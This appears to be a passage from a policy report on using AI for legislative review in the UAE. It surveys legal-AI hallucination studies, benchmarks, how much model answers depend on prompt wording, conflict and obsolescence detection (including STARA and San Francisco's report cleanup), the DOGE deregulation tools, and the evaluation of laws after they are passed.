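| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a search. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mostly because it seldom gave a complete answer, and nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Westlaw's rate is partly due to the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI and so had more room for mistakes. An office comparing tools should therefore look at how often each one gives a complete answer and how many claims its answers make, as well as its overall error rate.

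The tools still occasionally invented legal text, such as a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, but many of the errors the researchers describe involve real documents. In several answers, Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the court had decided. In another, it presented the defendant's announcement as the court's position. It also reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

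The most worrying error for a lawmaking office probably involves a Missouri law that made sleeping on state-owned land an offence. Lexis+ AI described the law as if it were in force and cited, with a working link, the Missouri Supreme Court ruling that struck it down. A system that made this mistake could recommend amending a provision that no longer had any effect.

Magesh and colleagues explain that better search would help only partly. Search tools mostly look for text that resembles the question, but a rule in that text may not apply, because it comes from the wrong jurisdiction or depends on a condition that isn't met. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by another judge.

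Even if the search finds the right ruling, the model has to distinguish the claimant's argument, the lower court's view and the final decision, which all appear in the same document. It may also follow its training data instead of the retrieved text. If thousands of training documents mention a 30-day limit and one retrieved article gives 14 days, the model may still answer 30. Retrieving an ambiguous provision gives the model the exact wording but doesn't settle what it means.

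The percentages are now out of date. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, and developers have since replaced the models of that time several times. The test is a better guide to the types of mistake a current system might make than to how often it will make them.

### Scores of newer models

Tests of newer models mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, a 2026 paper on training models for legal work, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest average score, 0.747, of the general-purpose models on ChJGBench, a benchmark of statutory law. The score averages several different tasks, so it isn't simply the share of answers that were correct, but it leaves plenty of room for improvement.

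Specialised legal models did relatively poorly, especially on tasks that call for a decision, such as one on fines, probably because their developers had started from outdated general models. This matters for the legal language model that Presight is developing. Legal training seems to help, since the paper's own method improved small general models, but it may not make up for a weak base model. An office should therefore test a legal model against the best general ones before choosing it.

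Average accuracy can also hide errors on particular kinds of rule, such as those with exceptions. Suppose a landlord must repay a deposit within 14 days unless the tenant damaged the flat, with a further exception for ordinary wear. A model that misses the second exception will wrongly tell the landlord that he can keep money for a faded carpet. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines a failure in frontier models that it calls "exception chain collapse". Legislation contains many such chains, and amendments can lengthen them.

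Researchers also sometimes ask models to predict who won a real case, but the scores can overstate a model's ability. In the Saudi commercial cases described earlier, a program that always predicted a win for the plaintiff would be right 62 percent of the time without reading anything. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) has a better design. It gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, 30 recent cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and had law students and other models judge the quality of its reasoning rather than just the verdict. Thirty cases are few, but grading legal reasoning by hand is slow. A lawmaking office needs this kind of grading because it has to act on the model's explanation of what a provision means.

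### Tests in Arabic

A model that scores well in English or Chinese may still read UAE legislation in Arabic poorly, and researchers have had fewer tests for Arabic legal texts. Abu Shairah and colleagues point out that influential multilingual collections of legal data leave out Arabic, and they built their Saudi dataset partly to fill this gap. It contains both court cases and the statutes that govern them, so researchers can test whether a model follows the argument from the facts through the law to the verdict.

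*ArabLegalEval* (2024) covers more basic skills. Its developers worked with legal professionals to write tasks from original Arabic legal sources. Some test whether a model remembers the law, and others whether it can reason with it. The developers also added translations of tasks from LegalBench, a large English benchmark, and legal experts checked the translations. These tasks are useful for testing whether a model loses accuracy in Arabic, but less useful for testing whether it knows the law of an Arabic-speaking country, because the questions come from another legal system.

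The more recent test by Shibli and colleagues, on finding the relevant articles in divorce cases, also uses Saudi law. A model could do well on all of these tests and still misread the UAE's codes, where the same term may have a different legal definition. The model would also need to handle the English-language rules of the financial free zones. The UAE government is best placed to build a test that covers both the codes and these rules, because it has the texts and employs lawyers who could write the correct answers.

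### Answers that change with the question

Much of the research on how models interpret unclear words comes from the United States, where judges often ask what a legal text would mean to an ordinary reader. In a 2024 case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a customer had sued a landscaper who installed a ground-level trampoline in the customer's garden. The landscaper's insurance covered "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful and asked ChatGPT whether installing the trampoline was landscaping, and it answered that it could be. The court decided the case on other grounds, but Newsom described the experiment in a separate opinion and suggested that such models might help judges.

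*Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) argues against using a chatbot's answer in this way. It describes an experiment in which Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT Newsom's question 100 times. They got a plain yes 68 times. In 18 answers, the installation could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and in the other 14 it depended on further conditions. Someone who asked only once would have had about a one in three chance of getting an answer other than a plain yes.

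The researchers then ran their own test with a small open model from the French company Mistral. When they asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping", the model answered that it can be. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the model answered that it is not typically landscaping. The added question seems harmless, and a careful lawyer might well include it. Waldon and colleagues present this only as a demonstration of what can happen, since they used one small model and a single answer to each question.

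Jonathan Choi, a law professor, studied the problem on a larger scale in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that several models' answers depended considerably on the wording. But a paraphrase can slightly change the meaning, so a changed answer is not always a mistake.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, each presented in nine versions that kept the facts fixed and changed only the final question. One version asked "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?", another reversed this to "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. The wording of the question should not change a model's conclusion, but the conclusion was the same across all nine versions in only nine of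 the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

That result makes the models look worse than they would be in normal use. One version asks whether the model disagrees that John is *not* covered, which would confuse many people. Most of the models were also small, with little training beyond predicting text, because the researchers wanted to test the claim that exposure to huge amounts of text is enough. Even without the four most troublesome versions, though, the models gave consistent answers for only a third of the disputes. GPT-4 did better than the rest, reaching the same conclusion in at least eight of the nine versions for 68 of the 138 disputes.

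Officials face a practical risk because the person asking the AI often wants a particular answer. If the AI calls Article 14 "unclear" under one wording of the question and "clear" under another, a ministry that wants an amendment can simply keep the "unclear" answer. It may do so without intending to, because people tend to stop asking once they get the answer they expected.

### The case for asking a model anyway

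Newsom mainly argues that these models learn from a very wide range of writing, from novels to online comment threads, so they should be able to predict how ordinary people use words. Some experiments support him. In three studies of judgments about negligence, consent and contracts, *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that certain models reproduced patterns in how laypeople think, even where these differ from legal doctrine. For example, both laypeople and the models were more likely to consider a deceptive contract term enforceable than fair. Judges and lawmakers with decades of legal training may no longer know how consumers read a contract, and a model might help them find out.

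AI models can reproduce a general pattern more easily than they can get a particular provision right. Purushothama and colleagues compared models' answers with those of more than 1,300 Americans on the same insurance disputes. GPT-4 matched the majority view 83 percent of the time, using its best prompt wording and a cut-off that the researchers chose using the human answers. Always guessing "covered" would have matched it 61 percent of the time. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and paint ran through the floor. Her policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water. Only 17 percent of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4's answer strongly supported coverage.

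Supporters can reply that human judges aren't perfect either. In a study of real court cases by the legal scholar Eric Martínez, GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople in 78 percent of the cases, and he concluded that models can track public understanding at least as well as the courts do. This comparison is fair and probably the best argument on this side. But a judge has to give reasons that a higher court can review, and GPT-4 gave no reliable sign of which 22 percent of its answers were wrong.

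Newer models seem to solve part of the problem. Petersen and colleagues repeated the insurance experiment with GPT-5, using fewer versions of each question. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-5, when it reasoned before answering, was relatively robust to changes in wording, but its agreement with human judgments was still lacking. This robustness also removes a warning sign, since a wrong answer may no longer change when an official rewords the question.

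A model that gives the same answer when a question is reworded may still change its answer from one run to the next. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme gave summaries of legal cases to commercial models with a reasoning step and asked which side should win. They found significant instability, even when they asked the same model an identical question again.

A lawmaker may also want to know how judges will apply a provision, which is a different question from how the public reads it. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) found that GPT-4o followed precedent closely and ignored how sympathetic a party was. Law students in the same experiment behaved similarly, but professional judges were influenced by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to act more like the judges and failed. A model that applies the law this strictly is useful for checking whether a text is coherent,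 but it would be a poor guide to how a court will treat a sympathetic party, such as a widow who misses a deadline by a day.

Lawmakers need a substitute for public surveys less than judges do. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) reports that some survey providers charge up to thousands of dollars, which is a lot for one lawsuit but very little for a national law. The office can survey tenants to find out how they understand Article 14.

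The model is probably better used to look for readings that people have missed. Waldon and colleagues recommend treating it as a partner in argument, with the human interpreter checking its suggestions. Miller, in *Extraordinary Meaning*, proposes generating many answers and sorting them into patterns, which might reveal aspects of the question nobody had considered. Both proposals were meant for courts, but they suit lawmaking even better, because a legislature can remove an ambiguity instead of having to choose between readings. The model could list every plausible starting date for the 14 days, and a lawyer could discard the unreasonable ones in a few minutes.

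Asking a model to list ambiguities in a legal text works only if nobody treats a short list as proof that the text is clear. Scher tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could recognise ambiguity in eight cases from a US appeals court. It disagreed with the court in four of them, no better than chance. Eight cases are far too few for a reliable rate, the model is old, and judges differ on how clear a text has to be. Still, without a much larger test of a current model, it would be unwise to assume a text is clear because a model finds no ambiguity in it.

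### What the scores leave out for lawmaking

Benchmarks need an answer key, so they tend to use questions that have an agreed answer, while lawmakers spend much of their time on questions that don't. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the example of whether a park's ban on vehicles covers an ambulance. Anyone who asks a model to settle this assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. Most critics have disputed that the model can supply it. The assumption that there is one correct answer may be the bigger problem for lawmaking, because a council that meant to let ambulances in should write an exception.

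Language models can converge on one reading of a text even when experts reasonably disagree about it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 Thai bar-exam essays. The humans and models largely agreed where the grading rules were explicit. On points the rules didn't address, two examiners read them one way and the third another, and both readings made sense. Twenty-two of the models gave grades in or near the majority's range, and only one came close to the third examiner's.

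Consulting several models can fail to reveal that experts disagree. In this experiment, the models came close to a consensus even though the experts were split two to one. Choosing the model that agrees best with a panel of lawyers doesn't help, because that also selects for the majority's reading. A better test would include provisions on which lawyers disagree and give credit only to a model that presents both readings.

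The standard benchmarks also leave out much of the work of combining rules from different laws. LegalBench has 162 tasks with 89,485 questions, according to *Thomson* (2026), and most of the tasks involve sorting texts into categories. Three families of contract tasks make up 86 of the 162. Only about 2.5 percent of the questions are in the group that asks for a conclusion from facts and rules. Most LegalBench tasks also supply the text to analyse, as Magesh and colleagues note.

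Officials aren't handed all the legal text that bears on a question. To find out what a tenant can do about a late deposit, the system may need the tenancy law, the general code on debts, a local rule on where to file a claim, and a regulation that exempts one of the free zones. A model that reads the first three perfectly will still give a wrong answer if it doesn't find the exemption. Its score on single provisions is therefore closer to an upper limit on how well the system will do than to an estimate of it.

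Finally, the law on a benchmark is usually older than the model. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan point out that training data is so large that it may already include the benchmark's questions, which makes it hard to know how a model with a good score would do on similar new ones. Lawmaking offices mostly deal with recent law. The training data may contain little or nothing about it, and much of what it does contain describes rules that no longer apply. Some newer tests address parts of this problem. *NitiBench+* (2026) is a Thai benchmark on how law changes over time, and *OpenExempt* (2026) includes a framework for creating custom benchmarks on demand, so an office need not rely on published questions.

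The UAE's new Civil Transactions Law would suit such a test. Lawyers could write questions whose answers changed when the law replaced the old code, and give the system both the new text and a few old rulings. An old answer would show that the system had relied on its training or an outdated ruling instead of the law in force.

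## Finding conflicting, outdated and missing provisions

An official who asks a model about Article 14 has already chosen which provision to examine. The UAE's system should also search the whole database and identify provisions that need attention. This takes three searches: for provisions that conflict with each other, for provisions that no longer serve a purpose, and for rules that other countries have and the UAE lacks. Each search produces a list of possible problems. Turning one of these into a recommendation requires knowing what the lawmakers intended or how people use the rule, and the text often doesn't contain that information.

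### Conflicts between provisions

Two provisions conflict if nobody can comply with both, or if they give different answers to the same question. To find conflicts, the system starts from all provisions in force on a given date. A body of 10,000 provisions contains almost 50 million pairs (10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2). Checking every pair with a language model would be slow and expensive, so the system would normally select pairs on the same subject first. It would then compare whom each provision covers, what it requires, under what conditions and from what date. If it finds a conflict, it quotes both provisions and explains the clash. But it may never compare two provisions on the same subject if one law uses the term "deposit" and the other uses "security sum".

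Suppose that Article 14, which now gives landlords 14 days to return a deposit, is federal law, and that a decree in one emirate still gives them 30. The system should flag this pair, but there are at least four possible explanations:

- The decree copied the old federal limit, and nobody updated it when the limit changed.
- The emirate chose 30 days on purpose, because the decree covers only furnished flats, where checking for damage takes longer.
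- The decree covers only tenancies that began before 2025, so it will stop mattering as they end.
- The constitution leaves this subject to the emirates, so the 14 days never applied there.

Only the first is clearly an oversight. The decree's wording may reveal the third, and its date is a clue to the first. But even if the decree mentions furnished flats, its drafters may have kept the 30 days by accident. To find out, someone has to ask them or read the study they submitted with the decree.

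Lawyers have long used three rules to choose between conflicting provisions: a higher authority overrides a lower one, a specific rule overrides a general one, and a later rule overrides an earlier one. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which describes a tool for modelling Italian criminal decisions, applied these rules to contradictory rulings and found that the rules themselves sometimes conflict. They could also conflict over the deposit decree, because the first favours the federal 14 days, the second favours 30 days for furnished flats, and the third depends on which text is newer. Even when all three agree, they only determine which provision a judge should apply, not how the law should be amended. If the emirate had a good reason for its 30 days, the better amendment may be an exception in the federal law.

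Temporary rules are another likely source of false alarms. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), which used a language model to look for faults in Greek legislation, predicts that the model will mistake some articles with a delayed starting date for contradictions, because a time limit looks like an exception that cancels the main rule. It also predicts that the model will miss circular references between two documents. These predictions are based on reading the model's output, and experts have not yet checked how often each mistake occurs.

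Another method is to translate provisions into formal logic and use an ordinary program to check them for inconsistencies. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) tried this on the US tax code, using a language model to help with the translation. The program then gives the same result every time and records each step, which removes much of the instability described earlier. But the test covered only one section of the code and one type of inconsistency, and a single person evaluated the results. The translation can also be wrong, and a logic program would still report the deposit decree as a conflict unless someone had encoded the exception for furnished flats.

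### How well software detects contradictions

Researchers struggle to find enough real conflicts for a test. *Classifying Norm Conflicts using Learned Semantic Representations* (2019) therefore used contracts in which volunteers had planted contradictions, yielding 228 conflicting pairs of rules and 11,329 pairs that didn't conflict. In the most common type of conflict, which was also the easiest to write, the two rules differ over whether something is required, allowed or forbidden. *LegalWiz* (2025) uses AI agents to plant the contradictions instead. Researchers can measure recall properly with planted conflicts because they know where all of them are. But planted conflicts are probably easier to spot than those that professional drafters overlook.

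Court rulings are one source of real conflicts. In *Clash-of-Leges*, Italiani, Moro and Ragazzi built a dataset from decisions of the Italian Constitutional Court. Another source is China, where officials check thousands of local provisions against higher law by hand every year. In *TypedCSIP*, Liu and Tan (2026) trained a model on pairs of local and higher provisions from a Chinese dataset. The model had to decide whether each pair conflicted and, if so, whether the conflict was over who is responsible, the conditions, the penalty or a definition. It scored about 84 percent on macro-F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to the four types of conflict and to "no conflict".

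This is a good score on a hard sorting task, but it doesn't show how well the model would do when searching a whole legal system. Of the 696 test pairs, 574 conflicted, so a program that always answered "conflict" would have been right 82 percent of the time about whether a conflict existed. The dataset also supplied the relevant higher provision, which a government would first have to find.

Language models did much worse when they had to find contradictions themselves. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) tested them on ten privacy policies. The researchers checked the 120 contradictions the models reported and found that only 18 were real, a precision of 15 percent. Two older specialised tools found no real ones. Each real contradiction was missed by at least one combination of model and instructions, so relying on a single combination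 would be risky. This task is closer to a government's than sorting pairs that someone has already matched, although privacy policies are not statutes.

Whether a system reports a contradiction can depend heavily on its instructions. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave six recent models tax cases in which the stated facts contradicted each other. The strongest models calculated the tax as if nothing were wrong when asked to solve the case, but reported the contradiction when asked to check the same text. These contradictions were in the facts rather than the tax law, but models could plausibly overlook conflicting provisions in the same way. A system could answer questions about deposits all year without mentioning that two provisions conflict, unless someone has it run a separate check.

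### Why most flags can be wrong

When faults are rare, even a quite accurate tool can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 provisions need to change, and a tool catches 90 percent of these but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 180 provisions correctly and 490 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs to change | 180 | 20 | 200 |
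| Fine as it is | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 670 provisions, but only 180 of them are faulty, so its precision is 27 percent. Precision is low because there are far more sound provisions than faulty ones, and wrongly flagging 5 percent of the sound ones produces more flags than correctly flagging 90 percent of the faulty ones. The tool also misses 20 faulty provisions, and finding them would mean checking the 9,330 provisions it did not flag.

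Precision therefore depends on how many provisions need to change as well as on the tool. If 1,000 provisions needed to change, the same tool would raise 900 correct flags and 450 false ones, and its precision would be 67 percent. So a precision score from a dataset full of conflicts can't simply be applied to a real statute book. To reach 90 percent precision with the original 200, the tool could wrongly flag only about 0.2 percent of the sound provisions.

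The UAE may be at the difficult end of this range, since it has just updated 90 percent of its federal legislation. If the overhaul had already fixed half of the 200 faulty provisions, the same tool would raise 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, and its precision would drop to 15 percent. Officials might think that the tool had got worse, although its precision would have dropped only because there were fewer faults left to find.

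A tool that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the 50 million pairs of provisions would raise about 5,000 false alarms, which is another reason to narrow down the pairs first.

A precision of 27 percent can still be useful if lawyers have time to check every flag and feel free to reject most of them. Lawyers who read 670 flagged provisions and find 180 faults have saved themselves a lot of reading. But it would be a serious mistake to treat the 670 flags as a list of provisions to amend.

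### Provisions that no longer serve a purpose

To find outdated provisions, a system needs facts from outside the text, such as a list of existing public bodies, court rulings and records of how often people use a rule. It can then list provisions that may be outdated and give a reason for each, such as a deadline that has passed or a duty that belongs to an abolished agency. A typical mistake is to infer that an unused rule has no purpose. A rule on evacuating a city might go unused for 30 years and still be worth keeping.

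Some provisions are clearly obsolete. New York law still requires the state's education board to report on action against "subversive" teachers, under a measure that the US Supreme Court found unconstitutional in 1967, according to Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026). The wording of such a provision may not show that it is obsolete, so the system would have to link it to the ruling.

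The strongest evidence that AI can help with this search comes from the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which Stanford University's RegLab built. A user defines a type of provision, such as any that requires an agency to write a report, and STARA lists every provision of that type in a legal code. It doesn't identify which of them are outdated.

According to *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025), the software first splits the legal code into pieces of roughly 1,000 words. It then gives each piece the context a reader would need, such as the headings above it, definitions from other sections, and the start of the sentence if the piece is an item in a list. Users can search every piece or first apply a broad keyword filter, which can leave several thousand candidates. Finally, a language model (Meta's Llama 3.3) compares each candidate with the user's definition,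 explains its decision and extracts details.

They tested STARA against three lists that people had compiled:

| Search | Already known | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the US Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

These are excellent results, especially the 514 provisions on crimes that the most thorough earlier survey had missed. The precision figures are approximate because the researchers checked only 50 results per search. If 47 of 50 are correct, the true precision could plausibly be from about 84 to 98 percent.

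The recall figures have a more basic weakness because they measure the share of provisions on existing lists that STARA found, and people had often compiled those lists with keyword searches. If those people overlooked an oddly worded provision, STARA's keyword filter might miss it too, and it would not count as a miss. Surani and colleagues acknowledge that both may miss the same provisions.

Much of the precision came from the added context. With the bare text and simple instructions, precision on federal crimes was 58 percent. Better instructions raised it to 76 percent, and adding the context raised it to 98 percent. Recall was about 99 percent in all three cases. But when STARA had to extract the forbidden conduct, the severity of the offence and the penalty, it got everything right in only 76 percent of a sample. STARA is therefore much better at finding a provision than at describing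 it fully, and a recommendation to amend a provision needs the full description.

General research tools did far worse on the same task. Google's Deep Research found 14 percent of the known criminal provisions and OpenAI's found 4 percent. A Westlaw tool found 7 percent and listed 121 provisions that don't exist. Developers have since released much better models, but the difference in design probably still matters, because these tools collect some relevant documents and summarise them, while STARA goes through every candidate.

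*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) points out that STARA achieved its results on one code at a time. A UAE search would have to cover many bodies of law that differ in structure and sometimes in language.

### San Francisco's reporting duties

San Francisco used STARA to search nearly 16 million words of city codes and resolutions for requirements that city departments write reports. It found 528 (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge*, 2025). The published precision and recall for San Francisco are only indirect evidence about this list, because they come from the search for commissions. But lawyers in the City Attorney's Office checked every result by hand, according to Apolitical. They concluded that the city could change 488 of the 528 requirements by ordinance. The others were in the city's charter, which only voters can change, depended on past public votes, or were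 already being updated.

The lawyers then asked the departments which reports were still useful. In June 2025, the city attorney proposed deleting or merging about 176 of the 488 reports (36 percent). Some were easy choices, such as a report the director of public works had to make every two years on newspaper racks, which the city had completely removed by 2025. *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology*, from the San Francisco City Attorney's Office, describes the same division of labour, in which the tool identified the reports and the office and the departments judged which were obsolete, duplicative or unnecessary.

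A year later, the proposal had grown to 362 pages. Mission Local (2026) reported in June that the clerk of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, said the official summary left out some of the changes and that she and a colleague had trouble working out what parts of the proposal did. Supervisor Myrna Melgar ran the text through Anthropic's Claude to understand it. She agreed with most of the changes but questioned some, and asked if the city still needed to track whether women are paid the same as men. The board postponed the vote by two weeks.

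In that time, the sponsors restored several reports, including those on sexual harassment and on domestic violence data from the police and the district attorney. Despite objections, the ordinance kept a change that has the city audit its use of surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. The board approved the ordinance by seven votes to four on 14 July 2026, according to Mission Local (2026), and adopted it on 21 July. It eliminates about 140 reports, roughly a third of the regular reports the code required, according to San Francisco Public Press.

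The supervisors' main objections were about policy and process, not whether STARA had identified the reports correctly. STARA was right to list both a yearly surveillance audit and a report on newspaper racks, since both are reporting duties. Whether five years is too long between audits is a policy question that depends on how concerned one is about police cameras.

A weakness of the consultation was that the departments that write the reports had more influence than the people who read them. Departments know what it takes to produce a report, but having to write it gives them a reason to call it useless. Supervisor Shamann Walton, who voted no, complained that everyone except the public had had a chance to comment. A government that copies this method should also ask readers before it writes the amendment. Counting downloads, as the Stanford team did in California, helps but can mislead,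 since an audit that only five people read may still uncover an illegal search.

STARA saved time and money on the search. It compiled the list of commissions in 20 minutes for $0.86 of computing, while the researchers estimated that doing it by hand would cost about $3,000. But the ordinance on reports still took 13 months from proposal to adoption, so the case gives little support to the UAE's hope of shortening the whole legislative process by 70 percent. City Attorney David Chiu said the city would probably never have started the project without the tool, which is a stronger argument for STARA than the time it saved.

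Some legal duties remain in force even though they are widely known to be obsolete. The US Federal Reserve has to report every year on obstacles to the circulation of $1 coins, although the government stopped producing them for circulation by 2012. Surani and colleagues note that the Federal Reserve has since recommended abolishing the report, without success. A better search tool would not help in this case, because the legislature has not acted on the advice it already has.

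Other American governments are now following San Francisco. RegLab has scanned 500 million words of statutes from all 50 states, and in July 2026 New York's governor ordered state agencies to look for outdated requirements, based partly on this work. In Maryland, agencies identified 20 percent of their reports that could be eliminated or merged. Stanford HAI reports that RegLab also offers states a model law under which reporting duties expire automatically. This simple remedy needs no AI, because lawmakers would have to justify keeping a report rather than notice that it is useless.

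### The DOGE tool

The US DOGE Service, which the Trump administration set up to cut government, aimed to eliminate half of federal regulatory mandates by January 2026, the first anniversary of Donald Trump's inauguration. Its "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool" would analyse roughly 200,000 regulations and pick out those that the law no longer required, according to a Washington Post report that The Lowdown Blog (2025) reposted. A DOGE presentation from July 2025 estimated that about 100,000 of them could be eliminated. That is the same share as the target, so the estimate looks as if it was chosen to match the target rather than derived from analysing the regulations.

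The tool had by then made decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation at the Department of Housing and Urban Development in less than two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, a summary of the Post's report. As the title indicates, the tool also misread the law. Misreadings are especially harmful here because the tool applies a legal test. If it overlooks the statute that requires a regulation, it will recommend deleting one that the department has to keep.

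Even a perfect reading of the statutes would not justify deleting a regulation that they don't require, because the regulation can still be useful. US statutes often leave the details to an agency. For example, a statute might require safe housing and let the agency decide how many smoke alarms a building needs. If the agency then deleted its rule on smoke alarms because no statute mentions them, tenants would be worse off.

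FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes documents on SweetREX, a tool DOGE presented at the same department in summer 2025. The tool would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Lawyers would review the suggestions, and department staff would decide. These steps resemble San Francisco's procedure, but the instructions made elimination "the default case", and staff who disagreed had to enter their reasons in a spreadsheet.

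This default is dangerous when many flags are wrong. Suppose that staff reviewed the 670 flags from the earlier calculation, let the 180 correct ones through, and objected to only half of the 490 false ones. They would delete 245 sound provisions along with the 180 faulty ones. With the opposite default, a provision that nobody had time to check would stay in force.

DOGE also claimed that SweetREX would cut the time for making rules by at least 90 percent. The claim rested partly on an estimate that people need about 36 hours to review 100,000 public comments. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the review often took weeks, even for rules that the department wanted to issue quickly. The documents don't show whether the housing department wrote or rescinded any rule because of SweetREX, so they are evidence only of how DOGE planned to use such a tool.

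### Gaps compared with foreign and international law

The third search compares national law with an outside text, such as a treaty or another country's statute. The system splits the outside text into separate requirements and looks for a matching provision in national law for each. It then marks each requirement in a table as present, partly present, contradicted or missing.

Missing rules are harder to detect than contradictions because there is no text to quote. *RegDivergence-101* (2026) tested software on 101 pairs of passages from American and European guidance on medicines, including pairs in which one passage omitted a point that the other covered. An older type of software, which judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, scored 0.03 out of 1 at detecting these omissions on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A small Claude model instructed to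 look for omissions scored 0.78.

This is a big improvement, but the test only covered whether one passage was silent. A lawmaker needs to know whether the whole body of law is silent, so the system has to search all of it, and it will report a false gap whenever it misses an existing rule. That rule might use different terms, or be in a general code rather than the special law where one would expect it, or in a court ruling, which a search of legislation would not cover. Following a recommendation to fill a false gap would add a second rule on the same subject and perhaps create a new conflict.

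Finding counterparts across languages is even harder. *Bridging National and International Legal Data* (2026) presents a prototype that suggests which provisions in Japanese, Korean and French law correspond. It leaves experts to assess the suggestions, which is sensible because two provisions with similar wording can have different effects if the courts enforce only one of them.

How much a gap matters depends on whether the outside text is binding. A country that wants to join the European Union has to bring its law into line with EU law, so it must normally add any missing requirement eventually. But EU directives set a result and leave each country some choice over how to reach it, so a national law may comply without resembling the directive. A comparison tool that looks for similar wording could report a gap where the country has chosen another method.

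The UAE can treat most foreign laws as suggestions. The Cabinet wants its system to follow new laws abroad in real time, but legislatures worldwide pass far more of them than any country could sensibly copy. Suppose another country requires landlords to hand deposits to an independent scheme, and the system reports that the UAE has no such rule. The report may be correct, but the UAE may not need the rule if landlords already return deposits on time or tenants can get them back quickly through a tribunal. To judge whether the gap is a problem, the Regulatory Intelligence Office would need to know how many tenants lose their deposits, which it can't learn from either country's statutes.

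## Measuring what a law does after it is passed

To measure the effect of a law, the Regulatory Intelligence Office needs a stated aim, an indicator that tracks the aim, data from before and after the law took effect, and an estimate of what would have happened without it. For example, even a complete count of lost deposits would not show how much Article 14 affected the losses.

For the cut from 30 to 14 days, the aim could be to get tenants their deposits back sooner, and the indicator could be the average number of days between moving out and repayment. The office would compare the averages for 2024 and 2025. It would also have to estimate how long landlords would have taken in 2025 if the limit had stayed at 30 days. Nobody can observe that figure, so measuring a law's effect is harder than monitoring an indicator.

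The Cabinet wants to track the impact of laws daily. The figures that government databases can supply daily are mostly counts of things officials handle, such as licences, fines and complaints. Figures on how people fare, such as rents or employment, often come from monthly or quarterly surveys. A daily tracker may therefore measure the work of government offices better than how residents fare.

Estonia had most of what it needed to measure the effect of its 2016 reform of support for people with reduced work ability. The reform aimed to bring them back into work, and the target was for 50 percent of working-age people with partial work ability to have a job by 2021. The OECD's *Keeping rules fit for purpose through evaluation and review* (2025) reports that Estonia exceeded the target. But employment might have risen anyway if the economy was growing, so the figure alone doesn't show that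 the reform caused the increase.

### How governments evaluate laws now

A *regulatory impact assessment* is a structured estimate of a rule's costs, benefits and side effects, made before or after the rule takes effect. The United States began requiring cost-benefit analysis for major regulations in 1981. By 2015, nearly all members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had made assessments of new rules mandatory. But according to the OECD's 2026 report *Smart Regulations, Strong Business*, officials typically start the assessment when they already have a preferred option or a draft, so it often comes too late to inform the decision. AI recommendations could make this worse, because each one already presents a preferred option.

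Governments are much less likely to check what a law did after it was adopted. Of 38 OECD countries, seven require periodic evaluation of all primary laws (roughly, those a legislature enacts), and four more require it for all major ones. Thirteen require it for only some primary laws, and 14 for none. The OECD scores countries from 0 to 4 on how well they evaluate primary laws, and the average rose from 0.89 in 2014 to 1.34 in 2024.

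Only seven of the 27 EU member states systematically check whether a law has achieved its goals, and six systematically look for unintended effects. The OECD reports that governments most often cited ad hoc political decisions as the trigger for an evaluation. A law that works badly without causing a scandal can therefore go unexamined for years. Even if the UAE's system only required ministries to evaluate every law once, a few years after adoption, it would put the country ahead of most rich countries.

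The obstacles are largely practical. In a 2025 survey, governments most often said that missing or outdated data and a lack of resources made it hard to measure costs and benefits. Only 23 percent of countries had established a baseline for the burden of their rules. The OECD also warns that benefits are often harder to quantify than costs, which can bias decisions towards removing rules. For example, a company can count the hours it spends on a safety form more easily than anyone can count the injuries the form prevents. An automated system that relies on the available data would probably have the same bias.

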